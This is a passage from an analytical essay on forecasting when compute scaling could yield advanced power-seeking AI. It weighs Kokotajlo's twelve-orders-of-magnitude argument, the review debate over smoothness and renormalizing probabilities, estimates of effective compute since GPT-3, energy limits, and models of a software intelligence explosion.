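Mathematics and programming are exceptions because a computer can check the answers. Developers can generate a million proofs or programs, keep the ones that pass, and train on those. A reinforcement-learning environment does this more directly by giving a model a task, letting it act, and scoring the result automatically. The check adds information that was not in the model's original output. A single pass or fail mark adds very little information after a long attempt, so this kind of training uses a lot of compute, which would be plentiful in the thought experiment.

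No program can quickly check whether a business strategy was wise or whether a treaty will last. People also have to build the training environments, and a model trained in a simulated company learns how the simulation works, which may differ from how real companies work. These problems matter less for APS systems than for AI that can do every job, because hacking and much of engineering are easy to check, although political strategy is not.

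Data might also stretch further than these estimates suggest. A commenter on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* thought text might already be scarce for the training runs of 2026 and probably would be by 2028 to 2030. But the commenter would not confidently predict that it would run out by 2030, because most published research had assumed unlimited data and few people had spent years looking for ways to learn more from limited data. Villalobos and colleagues expected such efforts to succeed. The resulting techniques would postdate 2020, but the Compute Fairy's researchers would also have five years to look for them.

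### The missing ingredient

A person learns to speak, read and reason from a tiny fraction of the text a language model needs. Some researchers conclude from this that current methods lack something important and that more compute would only make the same incomplete system larger.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, does not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks the missing part is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the system acts. He wants machines to learn such a model largely from video, by predicting the important features of what comes next and ignoring unpredictable details.

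Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also emphasizes world models but wants them to include explicit symbols and rules. In 2025 he pointed out that language models still sometimes made illegal chess moves, even though their training data included the rules and a huge number of games. This suggested to him that they were not keeping track of the board.

Other critics argue that language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience on the job. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can use what a user tells it during a conversation but does not get better at the work with experience. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of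 OpenAI, told Patel in 2025 that agents still lacked continual learning, among other things, and that fixing these problems would take about a decade.

These criticisms mostly concern language models, but the thought experiment also allows game players, evolved creatures and anything else that people could build in 2020. +12 would fail only if larger networks didn't acquire the missing ability during training and researchers with a trillion times more compute found no other way to provide it. David Krueger agreed with the critics that important ideas were missing, and gave only about a 15% chance that current deep learning was close to the best possible. But he thought compute could help find those ideas, and proposed using it to search for learning algorithms.

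It is also hard to tell from a network's design what it cannot learn. For example, although a transformer does only a fixed amount of computation for each token, it can take as many steps as a problem requires by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Written notes can also partly substitute for continual learning, though Patel's saxophone example is about how much is lost when experience has to be passed on through them.

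The missing abilities also matter more for some targets than for others. An AI that never learns on the job would struggle to replace most employees, which could keep it from transforming the economy. Carlsmith's definition of APS systems doesn't require continual learning, but it does require a system to model the consequences of its actions. If LeCun and Marcus are right about world models, their argument is therefore a direct reason to doubt that more compute would be enough to produce APS systems.

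### Gopher and the mathematics that followed

DeepMind's Gopher paper gave critics some of their best early evidence, and Carlsmith cited it for its finding that size helped less with mathematics and logic. DeepMind trained a family of language models on the same amount of text and compared their scores. The largest, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, but it sometimes scored lower than smaller models on tests of abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. The researchers concluded that scale alone was unlikely to produce breakthroughs on some kinds of mathematical and logical problems.

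The experiment increased the size of the models but not the amount of training text, and the Chinchilla work soon showed that Gopher had been trained on far too little text for its size. Most of the tests also required the model to choose an answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning.

Progress came quickly once researchers changed those conditions. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google (2022) trained PaLM further on mathematical web pages and papers to produce Minerva. The model wrote out its reasoning, attempted each problem many times and gave the most common answer. It solved about 50% of a set of competition problems, up from a previous best of about 7%. This was close to the route that Carlsmith gave 35%, a larger text predictor with some further training. However, researchers had only recently learned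 how much writing out the steps could help.

Reinforcement learning then made a large difference without any increase in model size. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2025) took a finished language model and rewarded it for correct answers. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. The improvement came from the extra training and the longer reasoning that the model learned to do.

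Scores on research-level mathematics rose quickly too. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems written by mathematicians for Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025 and rose several-fold within a year. If training compute grew at close to its usual rate, it increased by less than a factor of ten in that time.

DeepMind's researchers were therefore right that mathematics needed more than larger models, but the additions were fairly modest. People had trained networks by trial and error for decades, and OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to improve language models in 2020. Researchers did not yet know how well it would work on long written reasoning. With a trillion times more compute and five years to experiment, they would very likely have found out. Mathematics is evidence in Kokotajlo's favor if that kind of discovery is allowed, but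 not if only the exact training recipes of 2020 are.

People who expect scaling to be enough can also point to a much longer record. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes how more compute, power and data have consistently improved performance. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling the key to AI progress, though it also treats data and new algorithms as crucial. This record makes a sudden end to progress less likely. But algorithms were improving throughout it, so it is better evidence that five years of open experimentation would be enough than that a single run of 1e35 FLOP with 2020 methods would be.

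## What a probability at twelve orders implies about six

Nobody in this debate expected a training run at +12 soon, but Kokotajlo thought developers might be able to afford the equivalent of +6 by 2030. A high probability at +12 therefore matters for the near future only if it also raises the probability at +6. Kokotajlo thought it does, while Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, two early reviewers of his post, thought it need not.

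Shimi and Collman reviewed Kokotajlo's post with Jérémy Perret in 2021, as part of a project to bring something close to peer review to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They assumed that its argument for early dates required the world to reach +12 soon, and they found no defense of that idea in the post. From a quick look at Cotra's report, they thought that most of the expected hardware progress depended on technologies that did not yet work. They also noted that bandwidth grows far more slowly than computing speed. They warned that the post could backfire, because readers might conclude that transformative AI is a long way off if their most convincing picture of it needs an unreachable amount of compute.

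Kokotajlo replied that his argument did not depend on anyone reaching +12. Shimi reread the post and found that he had misread a key sentence, which placed most of the probability at or below 1e35 FLOP, not at exactly that amount. But he still did not see why Kokotajlo's five projects, which all use roughly 1e35 FLOP, should change anyone's mind about a run a million times smaller. Kokotajlo conceded that he had not explained in the post how to distribute the probability below +12, and he gave his reasons in the discussion that followed.

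### The argument from smoothness

Suppose a forecaster accepts 80% at +12 but only 20% at +6. The other 60 percentage points must fall on the six orders of magnitude from +7 to +12. Kokotajlo drew the most charitable curve he could for this view. It gives 1% to the hypothesis that transformative AI needs one more order of magnitude, 2% to two more, 3% to three more, and so on. These probabilities add up to 21% by +6 and 78% by +12, almost exactly the forecaster's figures.

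Kokotajlo set aside 2% for the possibility that even repeating evolution would not be enough, which leaves about 20% for the range above +12. If the forecaster spreads this evenly from +13 to +18, where Cotra's evolution anchor lies, +13 gets about 3%, while +11 gets 11%. Kokotajlo thought no one knew enough about AI to be so much more confident in +11 than in +13.

The table compares this profile with two others. Each name gives the probability of success by +12, then by +6. The last column assumes all the remaining probability falls between +13 and +18, which makes the average drop after +12 as small as possible.

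| Profile | Points per order, +1 to +6 | Points per order, +7 to +12 | Points per order, +13 to +18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/40 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 80/20 | 3.3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 65/25 (Carlsmith) | 4.2 | 6.7 | 5.8 |

For a forecaster at 80% by +12 and 20% by +6, the average probability per order of magnitude triples after +6 and drops by two-thirds after +12. Kokotajlo preferred something like 80% and 40%, with about as much probability in the first six orders of magnitude as in the next six. He thought a looser standard was enough for other people, with anyone at 80% by +12 having at least 50% by +9 and perhaps 25% by +6. He considered it overconfident to put 60% or more between +7 and +12.

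A forecast can reach 80% by +12 even if the probability it assigns to each order of magnitude peaks earlier. For example, a bell curve centered on +9, with a standard deviation of 3.6 orders of magnitude, gives 20% by +6 and 80% by +12. It puts about 10% on the eleventh order of magnitude and 7% on the thirteenth. A forecaster with this curve needs to be fairly sure that the requirement is somewhere around +9, but does not need to see a great difference between +11 and +13.

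Cotra's distribution can help us judge whether that is too confident. The rough version of her mixture has a standard deviation of about 3.7 orders of magnitude, excluding the 10% she reserved for requirements beyond any anchor. A bell curve that wide, with 80% of its probability below +12, has about 22% below +6. If the forecaster also reserves 10% for requirements that high, the figure at +6 rises to about 31%, because the rest of the curve has to shift left to keep 80% below +12.

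These figures are close to the 25% that Kokotajlo asked of other people, but they do not support his preferred 40%. Spreading 40% evenly over the first six orders of magnitude also puts 20% at or below +3, which is only a thousand times the compute of the largest runs of 2020. The argument works best against someone who accepts 80% at +12 and keeps Cotra's figure of about 5% at +6. A bell curve through both points has a standard deviation of only 2.4 orders of magnitude, so this person would be claiming to know the compute requirement much more precisely than Cotra did.

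Shimi defended a sharp drop in probability after +12 orders of magnitude. He thought that if projects like Kokotajlo's all failed with a trillion times more compute, current methods would have some fundamental problem that another factor of ten was unlikely to fix. He admitted that this reasoning felt strange and might be completely wrong.

Shimi's reasoning is a good reason to move probability from +13 to much higher amounts of compute, or to the possibility that no amount is enough. But it applies equally one step earlier. If the projects had failed with 1e34 FLOP, there would be little reason to expect them to succeed with 1e35. Someone who accepts this reasoning should therefore also doubt that the requirement lies exactly at +11 or +12, and has no obvious reason to put most of the probability just below +12.

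### How Carlsmith keeps a low figure at +6

The same question came up in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where Carlsmith at first took Kokotajlo to be making the stronger claim that everyone's probability at +6 must be at least half their probability at +12. Carlsmith objected that this seemed to require spreading probability evenly from +1 to +12, a much stronger condition than avoiding a spike near +12. After Kokotajlo explained his drawings, Carlsmith accepted something close to the argument for someone with 80% at +12. He added that his own total was lower, so he could use a flatter curve and still put more than half of that total above +6.

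Carlsmith's 65% leaves 35 points above +12, compared with 20 for someone at 80%. His average probability per order of magnitude therefore need drop only slightly, from 6.7 points below +12 to 5.8 just above it. A bell curve that matches his two figures has a standard deviation of 5.7 orders of magnitude and gives about 7% to +11 and 6% to +13. Kokotajlo agreed that someone with a total as low as 55%, Carlsmith's earlier figure, could put relatively little at +6. When Carlsmith raised his total to 65%, Kokotajlo drew a reasonably smooth curve for the new numbers too, even after reserving 10% for the possibility that fifty more orders of magnitude would not be enough.

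Carlsmith can keep a low probability at +6 because he is less confident than Kokotajlo about +12. If Kokotajlo persuaded him to go from 65% to 80% at +12, and he raised every lower probability in proportion, his figure at +6 would rise from 25% to 31%. He could instead leave +6 at 25% and add all 15 points across the orders from +7 to +12. His probability would then increase by an average of 9.2 points per order over that range, up from 6.7, which would give him the kind of steep curve that Kokotajlo criticized.

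Carlsmith's numbers also have consequences for the near future. Kokotajlo later guessed that someone with Carlsmith's probabilities, 25% at +6 orders of magnitude and 65% at +12, would reach 50% at about +10. A straight line between the two figures reaches 50% at +9.75. Kokotajlo entered a requirement of about 3e33 FLOP, ten orders of magnitude above GPT-3's compute, into an online version of Tom Davidson's model. He concluded that Carlsmith's figures roughly implied a 50% chance of a "singularity" by 2033.

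This date depends on Davidson's assumptions about how quickly effective compute grows as well as on Carlsmith's probabilities. If that growth stays fast, a forecaster can think six more orders of magnitude will probably be too little and still expect advanced AI only a few years after developers reach that level.

### Whether evidence about +12 reaches down to +6

Smoothness limits which pairs of probabilities are reasonable, but it does not show how a reader should respond to Kokotajlo's five projects. Shimi compared them to a plan for making something with 10^12 dollars, and argued that such a plan gives no reason to think 10^6 dollars would be enough. If the plan works with the smaller sum, its author should have described that version, and if it doesn't, it provides no evidence that the smaller sum is enough.

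Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Suppose someone is building a bridge near his hometown, and all you know is that it could need anywhere from 10^2 to 10^9 tons of steel. You then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. The local bridge almost certainly needs less than that, so you have to move the probability you had assigned to larger amounts. Kokotajlo argued that you should spread it over all the remaining amounts in proportion to their earlier probabilities, rather than put it all on 10^4 and 10^5 tons. You would then become more confident in 10^2 and 10^3 as well. This is called renormalizing, because it scales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100% again.

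The bridge is a good analogy only if Kokotajlo's post provides nothing more than an upper limit, and he recognized that it might provide more. Readers could reasonably suspect that he wrote about +12 because +6 would not have worked, although he said he had other good reasons. His calculations for Crystal Nights, the project that repeats evolution, also suggest that a +6 version would fail. But he thought that his scenarios overall provided little evidence either way about +6.

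Collman used a game to show why renormalizing can go wrong even when the new evidence seems unrelated to the lower amounts. You toss two fair coins. If the first lands heads, you score 1. If the first lands tails, you score 2 if the second lands heads and 3 if it lands tails. You then look at only the second coin and see heads.

| Score | Probability before looking | After renormalizing | Correct probability |
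|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

A score of 3 is now impossible, and its whole 25% moves to the score of 2. The chance of a 1 stays at 50%, because you score 1 only if the first coin landed heads, and the second coin's result doesn't affect that chance. Renormalizing would wrongly raise the chance of a 1 to 67%.

Kokotajlo replied that ruling things out and renormalizing still gives the correct answer if you count everything the observation rules out. There are two ways to score 1, and seeing heads eliminates one of them. This leaves a quarter of the original probability for a score of 1 and a quarter for a score of 2.

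The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If k is the number of extra orders of magnitude needed and e is the new evidence, then:

P(k | e) = P(k) × P(e | k) / P(e)

P(e | k) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if k is the true requirement. Simple renormalizing is correct only when this probability is the same for every k that remains possible. In the coin game it differs, because the second coin shows heads half the time when the score is 1 and every time when the score is 2.

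Collman then gave an example closer to AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that approach X is viable, in which case five orders of magnitude will be enough. Without X, there is almost no chance of success with that little compute. There is also a 30% chance that the requirement is +13 or more. You then learn that another approach, Y, has a 95% chance of being viable and needs at most +12. Most of the 30% has to move to lower amounts, but you have not necessarily learned anything about X. Renormalizing would raise the probability that +5 is enough to about 26%, when it should stay very close to 20%.

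Collman's real views had a similar structure. He guessed that about 80% of his probability for success below +4 came from powerful combinations of effects he had not thought of, and only 20% from developers doing the obvious things with more compute. Kokotajlo's projects are obvious things to do with more compute, so Collman thought they should mainly affect the 20%.

Suppose the same split applies to the 5% that the rough version of Cotra's mixture gives to +6. If the forecaster raises the total at +12 from 50% to 80% by renormalizing, every probability below +12 grows by a factor of 1.6, and the 5% becomes 8%. On Collman's view, only one of the five percentage points should grow, so the 5% becomes 5.6%.

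These answers differ only slightly, and both are far below the 20% to 40% in the smoothness argument. Renormalizing this mixture produces an 80/8 profile, with 72 points between +7 and +12. By Kokotajlo's standard, that is more overconfident than the 80/20 profile he criticized. A reader who starts with something like Cotra's distribution and wants a smooth curve at 80% therefore has to shift it toward lower amounts of compute, rather than only delete the part above +12.

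Kokotajlo had an argument for such a shift. He thought the case for +12 was almost as strong at +11, and almost that strong at +10. If so, his projects also count against the hypotheses that the requirement is exactly +11 or +12, and the lowest amounts should gain more probability than renormalizing would give them. In the formula, P(e | k) would fall as k rises.

Collman agreed that this follows for readers who think the projects would work with much less compute, but he expected some of them to raise their probabilities more for five to eight extra orders of magnitude than for one to four. He thought a single extra order of magnitude would be enough only if something radically unexpected happened, and he saw nothing in the post that made such a surprise more or less likely.

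Kokotajlo tried to restate Collman's position in terms of two uncertainties: whether people would soon have new ideas, and whether current methods would scale. New ideas would bring the requirement below +7, while current methods would need +7 to +12 if they worked at all. On this view, evidence that current methods scale would barely change the probability that the requirement is below +7. But the compute requirement distribution assumes the ideas of 2020, so it should not include new ones.

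Collman's version avoids this problem. He suggested that 2020 methods might scale unexpectedly well, for example because larger models learn how to learn more efficiently. If they do, the compute requirement was already unlikely to exceed +12, so there is little probability above +12 to move down. If they scale in the ordinary way, there is more probability to move, but most of it should go to +7 to +12, because ordinary scaling seldom succeeds by +6. In both cases, the probability of success within the first six orders of magnitude rises only a little.

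Kokotajlo and Collman did not fully agree. Kokotajlo conceded that readers know something about how his evidence bears on each amount of compute, so they cannot justify renormalizing by claiming complete ignorance. He still expected the evidence to favor low requirements for most readers. Collman thought the right change at the low end was somewhere between renormalizing and no change, but he did not know where. His own probability that the requirement was below +4 orders of magnitude had risen very slightly.

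Shimi accepted renormalizing as a way to revise the estimate of how much compute current methods need, but he denied that it should raise the probability that current methods will reach transformative AI before another approach does. A reader who expects another approach to get there first may hardly change their expected date after reading Kokotajlo's post, even if they find the five projects convincing.

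### If +6 passes without an APS system

Each profile also commits its holder to a particular response if developers reach +6 with 2020 techniques and do not get an APS system. The chance that +12 will be enough then becomes:

(probability by +12 − probability by +6) / (1 − probability by +6)

| Profile | Chance of success by +12, before | Chance of success by +12, after failure at +6 | Odds of success, before and after |
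|---|---|---|---|
| 80/40 | 80% | 67% | 4 to 1, then 2 to 1 |
| 80/20 | 80% | 75% | 4 to 1, then 3 to 1 |
| 65/25 | 65% | 53% | 1.9 to 1, then 1.1 to 1 |

The 80/40 forecaster loses the most confidence, because they expected half of the successes to come by +6. The 80/20 forecaster loses only five points, because they already expected failure at that stage. Carlsmith's figures end up close to even odds. The same calculation lowers the rough version of Cotra's mixture from 49% to 46%, so she would have almost no reason to change her mind about +12.

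If the first six orders of magnitude failed to produce advanced agentic AI, each of these forecasters should be more confident about the next six than they were about the first six. The 80/40 forecaster gave the first six a 40% chance and would now give the next six 67%. For the 80/20 forecaster the chance rises from 20% to 75%, and for Carlsmith from 25% to 53%. This is consistent, because the failure eliminates the smaller compute requirements and leaves the larger ones. But it makes failure at +6 a weak test of the belief that scaling will work, since someone who holds that belief can see six orders of magnitude fail and still think the next six will probably succeed.

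Failure at +6 would also be weak evidence for choosing between forecasters. Its probability is 60% under the 80/40 profile and 95% under the rough version of Cotra's mixture, so it would favor Cotra's mixture by only about 1.6 to 1. Success at +6 would favor the 80/40 profile by about 8 to 1.

These calculations use only one fact about +6, whether anyone has built an APS system. In practice people would also know what the models could do and what developers had tried. If the best models could carry out most long plans but failed on a few difficult steps, the 80/40 forecaster might reasonably stay well above 67%. If they were hardly better at planning than models with a hundredth of the compute, 67% would be too high. If developers had spent 1e29 FLOP only on predicting text, the failure would be evidence against Carlsmith's short-horizon route but not much evidence about longer-horizon training,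 which accounts for 26 of the 65 percentage points in his estimate at +12.

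## How much of the twelve orders has been covered

Developers may already have passed +6 in effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms and data as well as physical operations. The largest known training run used a little over three orders of magnitude more physical operations than GPT-3, but its effective compute is probably five to eight orders of magnitude greater. The evidence does not support a much narrower range.

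### Physical compute since GPT-3

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is roughly 1,600 times GPT-3's total, or 3.2 orders of magnitude. (Counting from the round figure of 1e23 FLOP gives 3.7 orders.) A run of 1e29 FLOP would need 200 times as much compute as Grok 4, and a run of 1e35 FLOP would need 200 million times as much.

In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Epoch estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

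Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use to train their models. Epoch AI estimates some of these totals from the number of chips and the length of the training run, and it considers its figure of 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok-3 fairly precise. It estimates others from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this second method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is about a third of an order of magnitude, so it hardly affects an estimate of how much of the twelve orders has been covered.

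Vladimir Nesov's unofficial analysis, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the largest text-prediction run of 2026 used 1.3e27 FLOP, and suggests that this run probably produced Anthropic's Mythos 5. That would be 3.6 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 used. Anthropic has not confirmed the figure, but the hardware for such a run exists. The largest data center known to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In three months at 40% of its top speed, it could perform about 2e27 FLOP.

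The record has grown slowly since Grok 4 partly because developers found better uses for their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because extra post-training (the reinforcement learning and other training that follows text prediction) gave better returns. OpenAI's total spending on research computing kept rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

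Grok 4's extra compute did not give it a clear lead either. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer, reports that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some observers suspected xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. If so, no single model in 2025 combined the largest training run with the best algorithms, and multiplying Grok 4's compute by the industry's gain in efficiency somewhat overstates the effective compute behind any one model.

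### Adding better algorithms and data

Researchers usually describe algorithmic progress by how much less compute a given level of performance takes each year. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 243, or 2.4 orders of magnitude, over five years; at sixfold a year, it falls by 3.9 orders. Grok 4 used 3.2 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-3, so adding either figure puts effective compute in mid-2025 about 5.6 to 7.1 orders above GPT-3's.

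| Gain in efficiency per year | Orders gained in five years | Effective compute in mid-2025, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5 | +4.7 |
| 3-fold | 2.4 | +5.6 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | +7.1 |
| 10-fold | 5.0 | +8.2 |
| 50-fold | 8.5 | +11.7 |

Several estimates fall near the threefold row. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists an Epoch AI estimate that works out to 2.8-fold a year, a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025). *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, or threefold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. But this estimate concerns the cost of running models, so its agreement with estimates about training may be partly luck.

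Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This guess is higher partly because it includes post-training, which most published estimates miss. The post also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same training compute but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Epoch uses such comparisons to infer a gain of two- to fivefold a year, or 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude over five years.

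The highest estimate, sixtyfold a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. At sixtyfold a year, Grok 4 would already have reached +12.

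The likely explanation is that catching up is easier than leading, because a developer who wants to match an existing model can train on that model's output. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so the catch-up rate is weak evidence of how far the frontier has moved.

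### Which gains count

Annual rates also leave the starting point unclear. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed newer components from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, improved it 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains.

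The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage widened with scale. They therefore replace the usual single multiplier with a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs C/f(C) operations to match the old one run with C. Extrapolating to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate that the transformer is 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. They multiply this by 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, and by 2.6 for everything else they count, for a total of about 3,360.

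This is a long extrapolation. The largest network had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that claims about runs of 1e23 FLOP are based on experiments that used at most 1e18 FLOP.

If the result holds, most of the measured progress is irrelevant to the thought experiment, because GPT-3 was already a transformer. Without the factor of 352, the gain is about tenfold, and some of that also predates 2020. Gundlach and colleagues quote separate estimates for improvements they did not test: up to threefold for better data, 1.7-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and tenfold for reasoning training, which teaches a model to think at length before it answers.

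| Gain included | Factor | Running total, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute of Grok 4 | 1,600 | +3.2 |
| Architecture and the Chinchilla rule | about 10 | +4.2 |
| Better data and tokens | up to 5 | +4.9 |
| Reasoning training | about 10 | +5.9 |

The total is close to the +5.6 that a threefold annual gain implies. It could be too high, because in the experiments the combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate ones. It could also be too low, because it omits much of what developers have learned since 2023. Epoch thinks the gain from better data has been much larger than a factor of three, since developers now spend billions of dollars a year on data.

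Whether the last row belongs in the sum depends on how one reads "today's techniques", which Carlsmith noted is ambiguous. If the thought experiment allows only the exact recipes of 2020, reasoning training is a new method, so its gain counts toward effective compute and Grok 4 stood at about +6. Anyone who reads the question this way, and thinks nobody has built an APS system yet, should already have revised their view to account for a failure at +6.

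If "2020 techniques" includes anything researchers would have discovered in five years with much faster computers, it probably includes the Chinchilla rule and reasoning training. Neither then counts as an advance on 2020 techniques, and the world has moved only a little beyond +3.2 orders of magnitude.

The broad reading makes success at +12 more likely, but it also means developers have covered less of the distance. A forecaster has to use the same reading for the probability and the distance. Someone who takes the probability from the broad reading and the distance from the strict one will expect advanced AI too soon.

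### How far physical compute can go

If the compute used in the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 1e29 FLOP in late 2028 and 1e35 FLOP in 2037. The first date is perhaps two years too early, and the second is not realistic.

Some sources of past growth in training compute will run out. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. It would then drop from fivefold a year to about threefold unless developers used more chips to compensate.

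The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI used all of them, it would gain at most one order of magnitude, and after that its compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

The total supply of AI chips is still tiny compared with what +12 would require. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s through 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. If all of them ran at full speed for a year on a single training run, they would perform about 6e29 operations. At that rate, a run of 1e35 operations would take about 160,000 years.

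Nesov projects training runs of 2e28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2e29 in 2031, so growth would slow from about fourfold a year to a little over twofold. Construction plans are consistent with the 2028 figure. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, the site would take a little over four months to supply 2e28 FLOP. Physical compute should therefore reach +6 orders of magnitude around 2030, although Nesov expects developers to be well short of data by then.

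Energy shows the difference between +6 and +12 most clearly. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the speed of an H100 as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. New Carlisle has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, so it performs at best about 6e11 operations per joule. At that efficiency, a run of 1e29 FLOP takes 44 terawatt-hours, about 1% of the roughly 4,300 that American power plants generate in a year. A run of 1e35 FLOP takes a million times as much energy.

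| Assumed efficiency | FLOP per joule | Energy for 1e35 FLOP | Years of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, 16-bit operations | 6e11 | 44 million TWh | about 10,000 |
| Landauer limit, a million bits erased per operation | 3.5e14 | 80,000 TWh | about 19 |
| Estimated ceiling for conventional chips, 4-bit operations | 4.7e15 | 5,900 TWh | about 1.4 |

Vasco Grilo's estimate under Kokotajlo's post used the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information (about 3e-21 joules at room temperature). Another figure, 10,000 years of US electricity, is based on existing chips rather than this limit.

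Grilo's result depends mainly on his assumption that each operation erases a million bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient 4-bit operation needs to switch only 30 to 3,000 transistors, so their ceiling on the efficiency of conventional chips is higher than his supposed physical limit. They calculate this ceiling by adding up the energy lost in switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leaking current, and put it at about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate the industry would need roughly two decades to reach the ceiling.

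A training run of 1e35 operations is physically possible, but nobody is likely to have enough electricity for one before the 2040s. Anyone who expects the equivalent of all twelve orders of magnitude sooner is relying on better software for about half of them.

### Whether software could supply the rest

Some forecasters think software could cover that distance quickly once AI systems do AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the day a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They hold the company's computing power fixed and model a loop in which better software does more research, which improves the software again.

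The outcome depends on whether each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r measures how much progress extra research effort brings, and p measures how well researchers can divide the work among themselves. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate r at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If p is 0.3, for example, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last at the median r, and 37% more at the lowest. The median is therefore close to the line between an explosion and a slowdown.

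They assume that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. The first four would bring it level with human learning, because a system trained on 1e28 FLOP would have used about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. The other 2 to 12 are what software might gain beyond human learning, an estimate they admit involves "a fair amount of guesswork". They give about a 60% chance that AI research would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about 20% for more than ten. They count a year of progress as roughly one order of magnitude of effective compute.

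Ryan Greenblatt is more optimistic. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which he describes as unusually speculative, he gives a median of six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation. He imagines a company that begins with the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers thinking at 50 times human speed. A year later it would have 20 million, thinking at 200 times human speed and each far more able than any person. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 slightly below 30%, nearly double his earlier figure.

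The work on scale suggests that a company with a fixed number of chips would have trouble finding or using the big efficiency gains if they appear only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt an explosion would last beyond a single order of magnitude. But Epoch AI observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does, though it considers the question open.

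These forecasts have a more basic problem for the question about +12, because the AI that starts the software explosion may well already be an APS system. AI that can replace every researcher at a leading company outperforms most people at a task that brings power, and it would probably have to plan and understand its situation to do so. If it is an APS system, the explosion would add its extra orders of magnitude only after the event Carlsmith was forecasting. The explosion could explain how developers get from the first APS system to something far stronger, but they have to reach the first one by ordinary means.

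### From a compute requirement to a date

A compute requirement distribution becomes a forecast of dates when someone adds a path for effective compute. If F(x) is the probability that x FLOP would be enough with 2020 techniques, and E(t) is the effective compute of the largest run in year t, then:

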